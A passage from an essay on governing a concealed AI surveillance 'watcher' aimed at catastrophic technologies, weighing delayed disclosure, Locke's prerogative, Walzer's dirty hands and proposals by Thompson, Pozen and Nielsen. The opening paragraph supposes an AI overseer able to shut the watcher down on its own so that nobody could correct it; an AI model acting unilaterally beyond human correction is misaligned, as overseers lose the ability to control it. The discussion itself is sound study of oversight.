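Even a perfect AI overseer would need some way to act on the abuses it found. If it reported them to the operators, they could ignore it. If it reported them to a committee, the committee would have better information but the same problems as before. If the overseer could shut the watcher down by itself, nobody could correct the overseer. AI can do most of the reading that oversight requires, but somebody still has to be able to act on the results.

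### Records that open later

The operators could also keep complete records under seal and arrange to publish them after, say, thirty years. If they gave an outsider a cryptographic fingerprint of each day's records, historians could later tell whether anyone had altered the records. The fingerprint would not show whether the records had been complete in the first place.

The prospect of publication might improve the operators' behaviour. Bovens points out that officials who expect a forum to judge them often change their policies in advance. But this works only if the operators care what people will think in thirty years and believe that the archive will open.

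Late disclosure also does little for the victims because, as Mokrosinska notes, it leaves little opportunity to put things right. At 300 deliberate abuses a year, there would be 9,000 before the archive opened after thirty years, whereas a committee reading accurate files would probably notice the problem in the first year. Some records could never be safely published. Instructions for making a black-ball technology would be just as dangerous after thirty years, so somebody would have to decide what to withhold, and the operators would want to make that decision themselves.

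### Judging afterwards

There is an old tradition of letting rulers break the law in an emergency and judging them later. In his *Second Treatise of Government* (1689), John Locke called the power to do this "prerogative". For example, a magistrate might pull down an innocent man's house to stop a fire from spreading. Locke thought the people would accept such acts if they could see that the ruler was acting for their good. If the ruler abused the power and no judge on earth could settle the dispute, the people might have to resist.

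In Locke's example of a house pulled down to stop a fire, the neighbours can see that the house is gone, who pulled it down, and whether there was a fire. If a concealed watcher pulled it down, the house would appear to have collapsed by itself. The watcher would be exercising prerogative without facing the judgement that, for Locke, keeps it within bounds.

The political theorist Michael Walzer considered a harder case in *Political Action: The Problem of Dirty Hands* (1973). A politician orders the torture of a captured rebel who probably knows where bombs are hidden around the city. Walzer thinks the order might be right and still leave the politician guilty of a moral crime. A good politician would feel this guilt and be willing to admit it, unlike one who has no scruples.

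The operators of a concealed watcher might also feel guilty, to their credit. But nobody else could tell them from unscrupulous operators, and their private remorse doesn't help the chemist. If they revealed everything once the danger had passed, people could judge them as Locke and Walzer would want. This is a good reason to limit how long anyone may hide a watcher, but it can't support a watcher whose operators never intend to reveal it.

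### Public rules and secret methods

The substitutes work best when people already know that the system exists, so the obvious alternative is to acknowledge the system and hide only its methods. Dennis Thompson, who with Amy Gutmann applied the idea of deep secrets to governments, suggests two ways to make secrecy compatible with democracy. A government can publish its general policy and keep the details secret, or keep a policy secret for a time and publish it later.

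Thompson calls the first approach "second-order publicity about first-order secrecy" (quoted in Mokrosinska). Officials disclose what kinds of things they are hiding, why, and who approved the secrecy. A law on preventive policing could state which weapons are prohibited, which devices the AI watches through, what officers may do and how people can complain, without revealing the warning signs. Thompson admits that people who judge only a general policy can miss what is controversial about particular uses of it. For example, voters might approve of "monitoring for weapons of mass destruction" without realizing that it would disrupt university chemistry.

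Pozen would require second-order disclosure, in which officials reveal that a secret exists but not its content. He combines this with consultation between Congress and the executive, checks inside the government, and changes in agency culture. He thinks even reforms wholly inside the executive could make many secrets much shallower. Such disclosure would suit a government that didn't trust the public with much detail. But each new entry in a register of secrets is a clue. If one appeared the week after a biology paper came out, other biologists would know to read the paper carefully. Publishing the register on fixed dates would help, though it would also delay disclosure.

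Nielsen wants to go further, with what he calls "provably beneficial surveillance". He means very strong guarantees, with mathematical proofs for the parts of a system that allow them and practical safeguards for the rest. His ideas include dividing the work among bodies with different motives and exposing surveillance agencies to competition. He is also struck by how little harm Apple seems to do to individuals, although it knows far more about him than the Stasi knew about most East Germans. This is encouraging, but the comparison is limited because Apple's customers can leave.

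His proposal would also face a problem specific to black balls. Software that provably looks only for listed weapons can't be used to look for striking workers, but it would also miss a weapon that nobody has thought of. If the operators can add to the list whenever they like, the guarantee against misuse loses most of its value.

| Proposal | What the public gains | What it costs in effectiveness |
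|---|---|---|
| Publish the general policy (Thompson) | People can object to the rules and vote on them | Plotters know that the system exists and roughly what it covers |
| Publish the details later (Thompson) | Historians and courts can judge particular cases | Little, if the operators hold back warning signs that still work |
| Disclose that a secret exists (Pozen) | People know what to ask about | Clues about what is new, and blind spots for plotters to look for |
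| Guarantee the limits (Nielsen) | Outsiders can confirm that the system keeps to its purpose | Slower changes, and possible blindness to new weapons |

PCLOB offers some evidence that the first of these drawbacks can be small. It notes that the US government has publicly described, without damaging national security, how its National Counterterrorism Center handles personal information. It recommends debating the purpose and framework of any domestic surveillance programme in public, even if legislators hear some details in secret. But these programmes target ordinary terrorism, where missing an occasional attack does not end civilization. The board also warns against drawing firm lessons from the disclosures that followed Snowden's leaks, because nearly all concerned programmes that newspapers had already exposed.

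The disadvantage of making preventive policing public depends on how easily people can escape the system. It would be small for the freedom tag, and deterrence could more than make up for it.

A watcher that worked through phones would probably lose more than it gained if people knew about it. In the earlier illustration, a hidden watcher faced 82,000 attempts a year and an open one 8,200. If the hidden phone-based watcher missed 1 per cent of attempts, 820 attacks a year would succeed. The open version would allow fewer attacks only if less than about 9 per cent of the remaining plotters left their phones at home, and people determined enough to destroy a city would surely be able to do that. A government that acknowledged its monitoring would therefore need devices that people could not leave behind, which would make the open system more intrusive than the hidden one.
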